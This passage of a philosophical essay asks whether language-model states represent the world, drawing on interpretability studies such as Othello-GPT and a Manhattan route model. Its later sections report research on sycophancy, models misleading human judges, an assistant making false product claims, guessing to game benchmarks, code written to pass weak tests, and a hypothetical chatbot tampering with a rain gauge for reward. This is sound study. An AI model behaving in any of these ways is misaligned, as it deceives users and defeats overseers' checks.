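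- Success has to depend on how well the inner structure corresponds to that particular thing. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids, but this would do nothing for the frog.

There is some evidence that language models meet the sensitivity requirement. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who found that a model answered questions about capitals by adding a certain vector to its activations. When they added the same vector in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

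The requirement about success is harder to meet, because a system that takes in and produces only text seems to have no task that depends on anything outside the text. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it, and a language model keeps answering "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next word.

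Williams responds to this problem with Shea's idea that a system's tasks depend on what its history has stabilized. Pre-training stabilizes the production of likely text, but a model could produce likely text partly by exploiting a correspondence between its internal states and real geography. It might start from a country's actual capital, then adjust its answer if the passage imitates someone who is bad at geography. Williams thinks that for models also trained on feedback from human raters, giving true answers can itself be part of the task.

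Williams also proposes a test in which researchers would change a model's activations in two separate ways. One change would make the relations between its activations for countries and cities match the real capitals more closely. The other would make these relations match how often the names occur together, which would probably pair Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. If the model exploits the correspondence with real capitals, the first change should improve its performance more in at least one layer. For a model that has only been pre-trained, better performance means more probable text rather than truer answers.

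The diary with initials shows how this could work. Suppose that researchers force unit U to match either the rain or the closing word, and leave the rest of the network alone:

| How the network predicts the word | U forced to match the rain | U forced to match the word |
|---|---|---|
| U tracks rain, and a later layer reverses the answer if there are initials | right on all 1,000 days | wrong on 60 days |
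| U tracks the word, and a later layer repeats it | wrong on 60 days | right on all 1,000 days |

Both networks have a loss near 0 before the intervention, so only the intervention distinguishes them. If the test came out as in the first row, it would be hard even on Millikan's theory to say that U represents the word, because the later layer succeeds on the initialed days only if U doesn't match the word. U might still represent that the notes describe rain, though. On days with a burst pipe, forcing U to match the actual weather would make the predictions worse.

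A model as a whole could be about text even if some of its parts are about the world. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* treats language models like scientific models or city maps, whose subject depends on norms for their use. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon even if someone tries to navigate Brussels with it. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define. This is compatible with Williams's suggestion that the model might produce such texts by exploiting a correspondence with real places.

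### Othello

Experiments on trained networks bear on three questions, which Goldstein and Levinstein also distinguish: whether a state carries information about something, whether the rest of the network uses that information, and whether training selected the state for carrying it. Probes provide evidence about whether a state carries information, and interventions provide evidence about whether the network uses it. Evidence about selection is harder to get, because we need to know why training kept the state.

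The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no information about the rules or the board. The model learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained 64 probes, one per square, to read from the model's activations whether the square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for probes trained on a network with random weights. When the researchers changed the activations to correspond to a different arrangement of discs, the predicted moves changed to match.

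Those probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes did little better than chance. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes do work if the categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. The error fell below 10%, and the researchers could steer the predictions by simple vector arithmetic. This is also a small clue about selection, because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, and the "mine" and "yours" encoding makes that easiest for later layers to read off.

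Othello-GPT may work out the board by many local rules instead of one general procedure. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues described its computations as a bag of heuristics. The interventions suggest that these rules contribute to a common state, which could represent the board. If each rule affected the predictions separately, there would be no such state. Frogs also detect flies by rough signs, and few people conclude from this that frogs represent nothing.

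In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks like this rely on the board when they learn something new. They assigned each board position a random answer, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at how it extended them to other games. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for giving the same answer to games that had reached the same board, while an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained network scored 0.62 for giving different answers to different boards, while the untrained one scored 0.84.

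The trained networks were especially likely to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. After further training to output the board, they often produced a wrong board with the right legal moves. This fits what pre-training rewards, since two boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction, and a transformer can go back over the whole list of moves at the next step. Training may therefore have selected for tracking only as much of the board as matters for the next move. Such states would still have content, though narrow, because a state can represent something without helping the network learn new tasks.

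However, networks sometimes encode more information than they need to predict the next step. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies simulated walkers that take 20 steps on a grid and have to finish at a set point. Predicting the next step requires less information than the walker's full position and the time. Transformers still learned to encode both, in nearly the same way whether there was one endpoint, two, or a set of obstacles. Later layers turned this information into probabilities for the next step. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, predicted equally well without a separate stage for the position. Good prediction therefore doesn't require such a stage, but training could still select for one, just as lungs have the function of breathing even though fish breathe with gills.

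Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello. After training on nearly 24 million computer-generated games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers also aligned the activations of different models, with similarities of up to 97%, and they consider this stronger evidence than earlier probes that the models learn the board. But similar activations show only that two models have learned similar things. The models in this comparison had trained on just 20,000 games and still made illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time on computer-generated games, so what they had in common was not a reliable guide to the board.

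Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, makes a more general argument from alignment. Researchers can align the word vectors of two languages well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated text. Søgaard takes this as evidence of what he calls weak referential semantics, which connects a model's states with other representations of the world rather than with the world itself. On a selected-function theory, this is evidence about the information the vectors carry, but it does not show why training kept them.

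Experiments with Othello can't settle whether a network's states are about text or the world, because the text always matches the game. The list of moves and the rules together determine the position, and the computer-generated games had no physical board that the list could have misreported. A test would need records by a clerk who sometimes wrote down the wrong square. The players would continue from the real board, so a network that worked out the real position should predict their later moves better than one that treated every recorded move as correct.

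### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate one produced legal turns 99% of the time. But the map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate gave a much better map. The researchers concluded that the network's model of the city was incoherent.

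Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in this network's activations. For each intersection, they took the network's average activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors let them identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

They also showed that the network uses these vectors. In a "teleportation" test, they subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 200 trials, the network chose the correct turn for the new intersection 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when they used the vectors of random intersections, and never when they changed nothing.

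The network made errors because it stores the vectors for 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activation space, where they overlap. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and another intersection's vector can become the strongest. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the taxi's true position. Training almost never included such situations. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

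If training kept a vector because it produced the right turns when the taxi was at a certain intersection, then the vector misrepresents the taxi's position when it is active and the taxi is elsewhere. The error may not show in the output. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, so when the network misrepresents the taxi's position, the next turn it produces is often still legal.

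The study also illustrates the difference between carrying information and using it. A linear probe could predict an intersection's latitude and longitude from its vector almost perfectly (R² = 0.988), but Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that the network uses this layout. They do think they have shown that it exploits its encoding of intersections and streets, as Shea and Williams require.

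The network that Beckmann and colleagues examined was trained on random walks. A network of the same size trained on noisy versions of the shortest routes encoded only 17.1% of intersections as accurately, though it did encode the direction of the destination. This suggests that what a network tracks depends on what its training rewards. But random walks cover more of the street plan, so the second network may simply have had less chance to learn it. A more direct test of selection would be to damage a network's map, resume training and see whether training restores it.

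Even if training did select the network's internal map, it might not have selected it for matching Manhattan. A program generated the random walks from a street map. If the city closed a street, the network would be wrong about Manhattan but would predict walks from the old street map just as well. Its states go beyond the list of turns and track a position in whatever produced the list. That position corresponds to one in the real city only because the researchers started from a good map.

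### Orbits and forces

Vafa and colleagues (2025) also trained a network on 10 million simulated records of planets in orbit. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. They found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass.

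Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the problem to the way the network received its data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They report how well linear probes could read off two kinds of quantity:

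| Past positions available | Forces (R²) | Shape of the elliptical orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks given more positions also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to a long record is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two points. The study used probes, not interventions, so it provides evidence about what information the networks carry but not about whether they use it.

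Liu and colleagues regard forces as the deeper kind of understanding. But the shape of an orbit is also a fact about the planets' motion and not about tokens, so failing to learn Newton's law doesn't show that a network has learned only about its data. The experiment does suggest that the same training goal can lead networks to learn different facts depending on how much of the record they can use. Something similar might happen with the diary. A network that reads one entry at a time has little evidence to use except signs of rain, whereas one that reads a year of entries could also learn the reporter's habits.

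### Places and seasons in ordinary text

The networks in these experiments trained on data that followed strict rules. For ordinary text, the best-known evidence comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. They used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical events from the activations of existing language models.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether models use such information. According to Williams, they used probes to find the directions in activation space that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then pushed a city's activations away from its true coordinates. The models became much worse at completing sentences about which country the city was in. Pushing the activations toward the true coordinates helped only slightly.

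Williams thinks the researchers should have measured success by the probability of the text, not by whether the answers were true, because the models had only been through pre-training. Williams also notes that they didn't compare the effect with that of a change based on which place names occur together, so the correspondence with real geography could be a side effect of tracking word statistics.

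*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much word statistics can explain. In language models, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle, and the paper reports the same circle in simple word embeddings like those of word2vec. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the paper derives the circle from this pattern.

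A simple version of their model shows where this pattern could come from. Suppose each word i is most common at a time of year tᵢ, and that its frequency at time t, measured in years, is

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + a cos 2π(t − tᵢ)]

If the words are otherwise independent, then over a whole year words i and j occur together

1 + (a²/2) cos 2π(tᵢ − tⱼ)

times as often as chance would predict. With a = 0.8, this is 1.32 for two words that peak together, 1 for words that peak three months apart, and 0.68 for words that peak six months apart. "Ski" would therefore occur with "December" more often than with "August".

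The researchers then removed all the data on how often the names of months occur together in Wikipedia. The circle still appeared in the embeddings, because the months' associations with words like "ski" and "beach" were enough to put them in order. No single association matters much when the use of thousands of words varies with the time of year. Language models also seem to use circles of this kind, for instance to work out which month is five months after November.

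This supports Williams's worry, because Karkada and colleagues can predict the circle from word statistics alone. But it also shows how a fact that leaves many traces in text can shape a network's states more than any one pair of words does. In the formula, t is the time of year a passage describes, whether or not the passage is fiction. So these statistics favor a state that tracks the described season, rather than a list of word pairs, but they don't favor real seasons over fictional ones.

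## Whether feedback selects for truth or for approval

Training a model to predict text may favor states that track rain in a novel as readily as states that track real rain. The argument from post-training relies on feedback about the model's answers to connect its states with the actual weather. But raters can reward only what they believe or like. If their beliefs or preferences differ from the truth, training may select for agreeing with them. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accordingly holds that fine-tuning directs a model's states toward people's beliefs.

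### The reporter as rater

Suppose a chatbot says whether each of the 1,000 days in the weather diary was wet or dry, and the reporter approves an answer if it matches the word in the diary. One chatbot always states the weather correctly. Another always gives the reporter's word. We then replace the reporter with a rain gauge that never fails:

| Who or what gives the reward | Rewards for stating the weather correctly | Rewards for matching the reporter |
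|---|---|---|
| The reporter | 940 | 1,000 |
| The rain gauge | 1,000 | 940 |

This makes it look as though any mistakes by raters would lead training to select for agreement. But it also matters whether the chatbot can predict the mistakes. Suppose unit U is high on exactly the 300 rainy days, and the chatbot has nothing else to go on. On a rainy day, "wet" has a 0.9 chance of a reward and "dry" has a 0.1 chance. If p is the probability that the chatbot answers "wet", the reinforcement rule from earlier changes U's outgoing weight by an average of

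0.9 × p(1 − p) − 0.1 × (1 − p)p = 0.8 × p(1 − p)

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so training keeps pushing p toward 1. A judge who was always right would give p(1 − p), so the reporter's errors slow the learning by only a fifth. The chatbot ends up calling every rainy day wet, including the 30 that the reporter called dry. But in pre-training p settled at 0.9, because the network was learning to predict the reporter's reports, including the errors.

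Random errors are therefore not much of a problem. Training can favor matching what the reporter says over matching whether it rained only if something in the notes, such as a mention of a burst pipe, can be used to predict the reporter's errors.

### Mistakes as failures of Normal conditions

A teleosemanticist can argue that even predictable errors need not change what U represents. On Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on how its past successes Normally came about, not on every reward it helped to earn. The reporter approved correct answers on 940 days, usually because the reporter had seen the weather. So perhaps a rater who knows the facts is a Normal condition for U, as oxygen is for the heart. On the other 60 days this condition fails, and a reward for a wrong answer is luck, like food an experimenter gives a frog that has snapped at a pellet.

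However, a simpler explanation is that the answers earned rewards because they matched what the reporter said. Millikan uses the least detailed explanation, which counted against including the rain in the case of pre-training. One could argue for including it here by appealing to the function of the ratings themselves. Suppose the developers ask only for true answers, test the raters on questions with known answers, and keep the raters who do well. Then an approval has the function of marking an answer as true. Similarly, we explain a rat's habits by food rather than dopamine because its brain evolved to release dopamine in response to things like food.

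This reply would support the conclusion of *Are language models rational?* (2024), which argues that feedback can reward truthfulness, so that truth becomes part of the standard of correctness for a model's inner states, which can then become beliefs. Grindrod describes the same kind of training more cautiously, as making a model more likely to produce outputs "labelled as true". Whether training for that label also rewards truthfulness depends on what the labels are for, and on whether developers keep raters for being right or for some other reason.

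The reply is harder to defend when raters are systematically wrong. Suppose they all mistake water from burst pipes for rain, and approve "wet" on every dry day when a pipe has burst. If the chatbot uses one state for all its answers about the weather, the rewards on other days can explain why training kept that state, and its errors on burst-pipe days may count as accidents. But training might also build a separate connection that raises the probability of "wet" whenever the notes mention a burst pipe. That connection has increased rewards only by matching the raters' mistake, so its function is to match that mistake, however much the raters know about other things. Feedback could therefore select for truth in one part of a network and for approval in another.

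The reply also doesn't cover raters who know the facts but prefer a different answer. If a rater knows that Tuesday was dry but rewards "wet" because the user hoped to hear it, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the reward.

### Agreement with users

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading AI assistants. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that they also found people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

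Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealized case, training changes the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as follows:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(k × r(x, y))

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and k measures how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose a user wrongly says that it rained on Tuesday, and the base model has a 0.3 probability of agreeing. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 73% of the time, the standard reward model scores agreement about 1 point higher. With k at 1, the probability of agreeing then rises to 0.54. If raters prefer the correction just as strongly, it falls to 0.14. Training strengthens whichever preference the raters have, but it changes the probability of agreeing very little if the base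 model almost never agrees.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor true answers or agreement with the user. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then sampled 64 answers to each that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and favored the corrections on the rest. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less common on the others.

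They suggest that a rater might favor agreement because a supportive answer is more pleasant or because the rater shares the user's mistake. The reply about Normal conditions could apply only in the second case, because it requires the rater's ignorance to be at fault. They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the people who write the prompts rate the answers too, since a rater who wrote the prompt will have any misconception it expresses.

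OpenAI encountered the problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days after the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in standard evaluations, and users in a trial had liked it, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

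OpenAI made several changes at once, so its diagnosis is tentative. But the case suggests that when training rewards both correct answers and pleasing ones, a modest change in the balance can visibly alter a model's behavior.

But not all sycophancy comes from raters. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to released ones, on multiple-choice questions. Even the base models, which no one had rewarded for deferring to experts, shifted toward an answer if the prompt included someone's claim that it was right. They shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. Pre-training may produce this behavior because claims in a text often help predict what comes later in it.

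The models' tendency to give way in conversation came mostly from post-training. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models gave up almost none of the answers they had held most firmly, while the released, post-trained models gave up between 6% and 52% of theirs. When the reply named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it 61–100% of the time.

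But Yao and colleagues also found that models began giving way to bare objections with instruction tuning, before any preference tuning. Preference tuning made this less common in the Tülu 3 family, whereas in the OLMo 2 family it became more common at each stage. So a model's sycophancy isn't by itself evidence that raters rewarded sycophancy.

### Convincing wrong answers

A model could also win approval by arguing well for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long stories and defend its answers, and another to write programs. They paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program. Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. With one of the two reward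 models used for the stories, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it.

This is weaker evidence that feedback selects for persuasion than it first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model for the story questions never received the stories. The language model received them shortened so much that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. When they gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

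They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human judges. Still, their comparison nearly tests whether a judge's access to the facts changes what training selects for. A judge without the story can reward only what sounds right. With the story available, knowing what happens in it became a good way to earn rewards. But the language model got the full stories at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the judge.

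In other cases, the model has the facts and the person it answers doesn't. In an experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, an AI assistant helped shoppers who wanted a product with a certain feature. Shoppers could see the price but not the feature, about which the assistant sometimes had private information. The researchers compared a model before and after training it for the shoppers' immediate satisfaction:

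| The assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same features and estimated its beliefs from the probabilities of its answers. These estimates stayed much closer to the facts than its claims to shoppers did. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it.

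We would expect this if one state kept tracking whether the product had the feature, and training mainly changed how later parts of the network used that state. But the estimate of belief is based on the model's output, not its activations, and training may not have changed the state at all. The table does suggest that the state was still in use. The assistant claimed the feature 97.8% of the time when it was present and 67.9% of the time when it was absent, so its claims still depended partly on the facts.

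The timing of feedback may matter as much as who gives it. A frog that swallows a pellet stays hungry, but the assistant was rewarded before the shopper could discover that the product lacked the feature. If shoppers rated the assistant after using the product for a month, false claims would probably lower its reward, and training would select more strongly for true claims.

### Accuracy and guessing

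Feedback can correct errors that are common in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that preference tuning reduces false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. We would not expect this if the models had learned only to repeat popular opinion, though the reduction might still reflect the opinions of better-informed raters.

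Even a grader who always knows the correct answer can encourage false ones. Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that says "I don't know" to the rest scores 70, and the one that always guesses scores about 76. If the test subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 70, but the second would score about 52.

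Kalai and colleagues think this is an important reason models keep making things up after post-training. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time. The tests are not always part of training, but developers try to build models that do well on them.

The states behind the answers can still be about birthdays when guesses are rewarded in this way. Like the monkeys' eagle calls, the guesses can be mostly wrong and still have definite content, because a guessed date earns a point only if it is right. Taking away a point for wrong answers would make a model more cautious without changing which answers count as correct.

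### Answers that a program can check

A program that checks answers can take raters' opinions out of the reward. Formal proof is the clearest case. If a sound proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, so a model can't earn the reward with an argument that only looks convincing. People still choose the axioms and the theorem, and the reward depends on a mathematical fact, so this doesn't help connect a model's states with empirical facts, such as whether it is raining.

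Tests of computer code do involve events in the world, but they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. They did this to imitate human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed all the human judges' tests.

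A checker can measure a fact about the world and still be a proxy for what its designers care about. Whether a program passes tests on two easy inputs, for example, is a fact about the program rather than an opinion. If training selects a state for carrying information about this fact, the state is about how the program handles those two inputs, not whether the program is correct. Shapira and colleagues say we should treat a checkable reward that favors the wrong answers as a mistake in specifying the check. That describes the designers' error well, but what training selected for depends on the check they actually used.

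Results from tools vary in a similar way. If an agent's reward depends on a thermometer reading, the temperature plays a direct part in its training. But if the reward depends on matching a web page about the temperature, the agent is in the same position as the chatbot that had to match the diary.

A model may also learn to influence the check. Suppose the chatbot controls a garden sprinkler that can fill the rain gauge. It could turn on the sprinkler every day, answer "wet" every day, and earn all 1,000 rewards. Reporting the weather correctly would earn just as many, so training would favor the trick only if it was easier to learn or if the chatbot often misjudged the weather. Once the chatbot relied on the trick, the rain would no longer explain its rewards. If U had helped it answer correctly before then, U might keep its earlier function for a while, but the new rewards would not help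 maintain that function.

### Cojocariu's objection

Cojocariu thinks that even perfect raters could not give a language model's states content about the world. A frog that snaps at the wrong thing goes hungry itself, but a model that is wrong about the weather suffers no such consequence. The model receives only a score from the raters for how good an answer was, so its connection with the world is merely derived from theirs.

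This doesn't seem decisive, because animals can also acquire functions from someone else's judgments. For example, a handler might reward a dog for sitting down when it smells explosives. Explosives have never helped or harmed the dog, and the handler decides what counts as success. But some state in the dog surely has the function of detecting explosives, if the handler knew where they were during training. If decoys regularly fooled the handler, the dog might instead have learned to detect whatever fooled the handler. So it matters what the trainer knew, but a trainer can still supply the standard of success.

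The dog does smell the explosives, however, and Cojocariu's second point is that a model has no comparable contact with what it supposedly represents. A fly controls a frog's detector from moment to moment, whereas rain is only a distant cause of a model's weights. The best reply extends Coelho Mollo and Millière's point that most people's thoughts about uranium depend on what others have told them. If someone caught in the rain types that the streets are getting wet, the rain helps cause U's activation at that moment and is not just a distant cause of the weights, although the causal chain is less reliable because it runs through a person instead of through light.

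Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. The settlers come to use words like "outside" differently, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world, not the world itself. But a frog in a laboratory full of pellets would also keep snapping, because its detector acquired its function elsewhere. On a selected-function theory, we should expect states that acquired their functions on Earth to produce bad advice on Mars. The bad advice can even count as evidence that the states have content, since a state has to be about the air outside to be wrong about it.

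Finally, Cojocariu claims that no test conducted in language could distinguish a system that is connected with the world from one that has mastered the traces the world leaves in language. This may be true of the kind of lived experience that Cojocariu thinks a real connection requires, but a test in language can distinguish the chatbot that tracks the rain from the one that tracks the reporter. The two give different answers on 60 days, and anyone who remembers the weather on those days can tell them apart by reading their answers.

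## Which training stage fixes content

Pre-training shapes a chatbot's inner states before raters or automatic checks reward its answers. Many chatbots go through next-token prediction, instruction tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning, and each stage has a different measure of success. Pre-training may have built unit U because U helped predict the reporter's closing word, and later stages may have kept U because it helped the chatbot describe the weather. We then need to know which part of this history determines what U represents.

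The stages don't always favor different contents. In the diary with initials, a network can predict every closing word by tracking the rain and reversing its answer on the initialed days. If pre-training had produced a U that tracked the rain in this way, judges who reward accurate answers would favor the same content, and it wouldn't matter which stage fixed it. The question is harder if pre-training selected U for matching the closing word, and judges who had been outdoors then rewarded the chatbot for stating the weather correctly.

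### Four possible rules

There are at least four ways to settle this case:

- The stage that first selected U decides what it represents.
- The most recent stage decides.
- Each stage adds a function and takes none away.
- A later stage changes U's content only if it changed U, or actively kept it, because of what U does for the new task.

The rules disagree about days on which it rained but the reporter wrote "dry":

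| Rule | What U represents after post-training | High U on a rainy day called "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| First stage decides | the word | wrong |
| Latest stage decides | the rain | correct |
| Stages add functions | the rain and the word | correct about one, wrong about the other |
| Only changed or kept states get new content | the rain if post-training changed or kept U for tracking it, otherwise the word | depends on what post-training did |

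Writers seem to use different rules to decide which training stage fixes content. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that fine-tuning redirects a model's states from word statistics toward people's beliefs, which suggests that the latest stage fixes their content. Williams holds in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that human feedback can likewise change a model's task from producing probable text to giving true answers. The same intervention on the same state could therefore count as a failure before post-training and an improvement after it.

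*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the first rule. It argues that current alignment methods mainly control a model's output and barely alter its inner representations, so its core semantic abilities stay the same. Its evidence is that earlier GPT models had similar abilities before developers introduced these methods. But like Grindrod's similar objection, this bears on where the abilities came from, not on what the states are now for.

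The third rule also has a problem. A feather can both keep a bird warm and help it fly, but U can't match both the rain and the word on the 60 days when they differ. This might be harmless if separate parts of the network use U for separate jobs. A chatbot can still continue a diary entry when asked, so U might represent the word for the part that continues the entry and the rain for the part that answers questions. But if a single later unit does both jobs, the third rule leaves U's content indeterminate.

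### Feathers, bones and disused eyes

Biologists often deal with traits that selection has favored for different effects at different times. Feathers may have first spread because they kept animals warm, though some biologists think they were for flight from the start. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe adaptation as happening in stages. They say we need to mention flight as much as warmth to explain why there are so many feathers in the world.

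The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used such cases in 1994 to argue for a "modern history" theory of functions. On this theory, a part has the function of doing something if parts of its kind exist now partly because earlier ones were recently selected for doing it. In *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (1999), Schwartz sets out the case for this theory before criticizing it. Bones may have begun as a way to store phosphates, and the organs some eels use to stun prey may have begun as organs for sensing it. If the original selection determined function, the function of bones would still be to store phosphates, and the function of the eels' organs would still be to sense prey.

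Disused traits suggest that a trait does not keep every function it was ever selected for. Selection once favored the eyes of naked mole rats for seeing, but the animals no longer see with them, and biologists consider such vestiges to have lost their function. On the modern history theory, a trait loses a function when selection stops favoring it for that function.

The theory has to say how recent the selection must be. Godfrey-Smith doesn't, but Paul Griffiths, who defends a similar theory, offers a standard. The relevant period of selection must be long enough that, at the normal rate of mutation, a useless trait would have begun to degenerate, as eyes do in cave animals. In a network trained with weight decay, we could count the steps an unused connection takes to fade. Without weight decay, an unused connection may never fade, so this standard wouldn't give us a period.

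A network's latest training stage can also be very brief. Suppose developers finish by training the chatbot for an afternoon to be more polite. If the latest stage fixed the content of every state, U would now have either a function concerning politeness or no function at all. More plausibly, politeness training has no bearing on U's function unless it acted on U.

Schwartz objects that a useful trait can survive without any recent selection for its usefulness. There may have been no variation for selection to act on, or selection may have kept the trait for some other reason. For example, researchers expected a mouse gene called Syk to matter for the development of immune cells. When they disabled it, most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also affects blood vessels. Selection may therefore keep the gene for its effect on blood vessels, even if it also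 helps the immune system.

The same could happen in a network. U could survive preference tuning without being useful in it. It could also survive because it helps with something else, such as grammar.

Schwartz proposes a different theory, on which a trait has a function if selection once favored it for some effect, perhaps long ago, and that effect has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. We can apply the theory to U by replacing survival and reproduction with success in training or use. Suppose the chatbot relies on U to answer questions about the weather, but post-training never changes U. If pre-training had already selected U for tracking rain, as a means of predicting text, then U still has that function because it has recently been useful.

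But suppose pre-training selected U only for matching the word, and no later stage selected it for tracking rain. Suppose also that matching the word no longer helps, because nothing now rewards predicting it. On Schwartz's theory U would have no function, like a mole rat's eyes, even though the chatbot relies on it every day. Anyone who thinks this reliance alone gives U a function has adopted a theory like Bigelow and Pargetter's, on which history doesn't matter.

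### Lucky Pre-Training

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that two models with identical weights can differ in content if one went through preference tuning and the other reached those weights by pre-training alone. They call this case Lucky Pre-Training. The lucky model has a training history, so it isn't a Swamp LLM, and its states can have any function that learning to predict text can give them.

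If pre-training selects U for matching the word, all four rules imply that U represents the word in the lucky model. The rules give different results for the tuned model. If the first stage fixes content, U represents the word in both models, so Coelho Mollo and Millière have to reject this rule. If the latest stage fixes content, U represents the rain in the tuned model, and if functions accumulate, it represents both the word and the rain there.

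On the fourth rule, the two models differ in content only in the states that preference tuning changed or kept for its own task. This rule seems to fit Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument best, since they say in their later post that certain states persist through fine-tuning because the information they carry helps the model give true answers. Their argument doesn't apply to states that persist for other reasons.

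According to the same post, a good theory of content for networks should, among other things, help us predict what happens when we intervene on a network's states. A difference in content between these two models can't help with that, just as it can't for the Swamp LLM and its trained twin. It could only help explain why the states are there and which activations count as errors. This won't satisfy someone who wants content mainly for prediction, but biologists accept the same limitation when they call an eye vestigial, since the eye's function depends partly on what it used to do.

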